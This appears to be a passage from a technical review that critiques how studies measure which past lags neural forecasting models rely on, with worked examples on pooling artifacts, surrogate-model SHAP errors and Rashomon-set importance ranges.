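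2. The pooling layer combines results 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on up to 57 and 58. Result 59 has no partner, so the layer drops it.
3. Result 59 is the only one that includes lag 1. Lag 2 is also part of result 58, together with lag 3, so it still reaches the output.

The same would happen with any even window length. Lags 2 and 3 would then be the most recent inputs the network could use, which matches the SHAP and LIME results. If so, the agreement between SHAP and LIME is good evidence that the network ignored lag 1, but no evidence that lag 1 was uninformative. Changing lag 1 and checking whether the forecast changes would test whether the network ignores it, and retraining with an odd window length would test whether pooling is the reason.

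The study doesn't report forecast errors or repeated fits, so it is unclear whether the networks were equally accurate or whether another seed would produce similar profiles. Valensky and Mohaghegh also used DeepSHAP for the LSTM, whose gates make that estimator less reliable.

### Three recurrent networks with the same error

Recurrent networks can also differ from one another. *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data* (Freeborough, 2022) compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified LSTM with fewer gates. Each received 92 trading days of S&P 500 data and predicted the closing price seven days ahead. Their symmetric percentage errors were almost equal, at 1.83%, 1.81% and 1.81%.

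Freeborough used two perturbation tests and integrated gradients instead of SHAP. One perturbation test replaced a single value with the average of earlier values, the other increased all of a day's inputs by 1%, and both recorded how much the forecasts changed. Because the three networks predict the same quantity, their results are on a common scale.

All three relied most on lags 1 to 3. The LSTM gave little importance to lags beyond 15, while the GRU used information from much further back. One might expect the opposite, since the LSTM's design gives it more control over what it retains. Freeborough suggests that the LSTM deliberately discarded old information to improve its forecasts. The simpler conclusion is that it could have used older lags but training did not lead it to.

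The GRU also responded somewhat more to the three oldest days than to those just after them. This may be an edge effect, since the network starts every window from a state of zero and handles the first few inputs differently. Freeborough instead interprets it as a sign that the market's strength at the start of a financial quarter is informative. That seems less plausible, because the window is longer than a quarter, at 92 trading days, and moves forward one day at a time, so its oldest day can fall anywhere in a quarter. The charts also use a logarithmic scale, on which a tiny increase can look substantial.

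In the simple recurrent network, the integrated gradients alternated in sign from one lag to the next and became smaller at longer lags. Negative feedback would produce this pattern, although Freeborough describes it as random adjustment. For example, if the network multiplies its old state by −0.8 and adds each new input, the four most recent lags have weights of 1, −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51.

The study trained one network of each kind. The simple network had one layer with 64 units, while the other two had two layers with 128. The GRU's reliance on distant lags could therefore be specific to that one network.

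### SHAP values for the wrong model

In *AI-Based Demand Forecasting and Load Balancing for Optimising Energy use in Healthcare*, Rahimi and Patel (2025) compared three forecasters of a hospital's hourly electricity demand: ARIMA, a linear model based on past values and past errors; Prophet, which adds together a trend and seasonal patterns; and an LSTM with a 24-hour window. They concluded that ARIMA and Prophet rely on a few lags, while the LSTM uses a wider range.

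But they computed SHAP values for tree-based substitutes, not for the forecasters themselves. They trained these substitutes on the last 24 values, using random forests for ARIMA and Prophet and boosted trees for the LSTM.

| Mean absolute SHAP value | ARIMA | Prophet | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | 153.89 | 153.89 | 163.85 |
| Lag 12 | 25.46 | 25.46 | 30.04 |
| Lag 24 | 13.22 | 13.22 | not given |

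ARIMA and Prophet have identical SHAP values to two decimal places, although their forecasts have very different errors. This is most likely because both columns describe essentially the same random forest, trained to predict demand itself. The values for Prophet are certainly wrong, because Prophet calculates its forecast from the date and time and takes no lags as inputs. Its correct SHAP value is zero at every lag. The ARIMA model has no separate term for lag 12 or lag 24, and its coefficients would have shown its dependence on the past directly.

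Even if the numbers are accurate, they hardly support the conclusion about the LSTM. Lag 1 is 6.0 times as important as lag 12 in the first two columns and 5.5 times as important in the third. The accuracy comparison is also uneven because the LSTM predicts the next hour while the ARIMA forecast covers 48 hours.

A substitute model is useful only if its forecasts closely match the original's. For an LSTM with 24 inputs, a substitute is unnecessary because permutation sampling is easy to run on the network itself.

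### Separating architecture from everything else

None of these studies varies architecture, training method, seed and dataset together. The volatility study varies the first three on one dataset, while Zhao and colleagues vary architecture and dataset but use only one seed. Separating the effects of all four would require training every architecture with every optimizer on every dataset, using several seeds each time. With four architectures, three optimizers, six datasets and five seeds, that would be 360 networks.

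To compare the architectures fairly, researchers would need to calculate SHAP values the same way for every network, tune each with equal effort, and train each until its validation error is stable. Keeping only networks whose error is within a set tolerance of the best for each dataset would prevent differences in accuracy from being mistaken for differences in which lags the networks rely on.

The analyst could then split the variation in the profiles, just as the formula above splits the distance between forecasts. Variation between seeds shows how much a profile changes with ordinary retraining. The claim that LSTMs in general use older lags than transformers requires an average difference that is large compared with how much that difference varies between datasets. Training more seeds on one dataset can't establish this.

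One dataset should be artificial, with known lags, to reveal errors like the missing lag 1. Some should contain only one series, because a network trained on many series may use old lags only to tell the series apart, as Butera and colleagues showed.

### Reporting importance as a range

If many networks forecast equally well, an analyst can report how much an input's importance varies among them. *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) defines a model's reliance on an input as its error after shuffling that input divided by its original error. A reliance of 1 means shuffling does not change the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that forecast about equally well.

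Suppose lags 1 and 2 each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and the next value is their average plus noise with variance 0.5. The model class contains every weighted average of the two lags. With a tolerance of 1%, all these models belong to the Rashomon set.

| | Lag 1 only | Equal weights | Lag 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Reliance on lag 1 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
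| Reliance on lag 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Reliance on both, shuffled together | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Model class reliance ranges from 1.0 to 4.9 for each lag, so a good forecaster may ignore either lag or depend on it heavily. It ranges only from 4.9 to 5.0 for the two lags together. Comparisons between architectures will therefore often be more reliable for blocks of lags than for single lags.

Repeated fits of a neural network usually cover only part of the Rashomon set. The interquartile bands in the volatility study show even less of it, because they leave out half of the fits at each lag. An analyst could look for the lowest and highest reliance on a block of lags within the set by training networks with an added penalty that discourages or encourages that reliance, and keeping those whose error stays within the tolerance.

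A range also doesn't show which values are typical, and it can change if the data change slightly. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023) address both problems in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*. They draw many new samples from the data and find the near-optimal models for each one. For each input, they calculate the fraction of those models in which its importance is below any given level, then average these fractions over the samples. This gives a distribution of the input's importance. The method works best with models such as small decision trees, for which a computer can list the whole Rashomon set.

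A forecasting version would have to resample long blocks of time instead of individual days, to preserve the links between neighbouring values. With a panel of shares, each block should include all shares on the same dates, because they tend to become volatile together. The analyst could then report, for example, the fraction of near-optimal LSTMs in which lags 23 to 66 account for more than a fifth of the total importance, and compare it with the fraction for convolutional networks.
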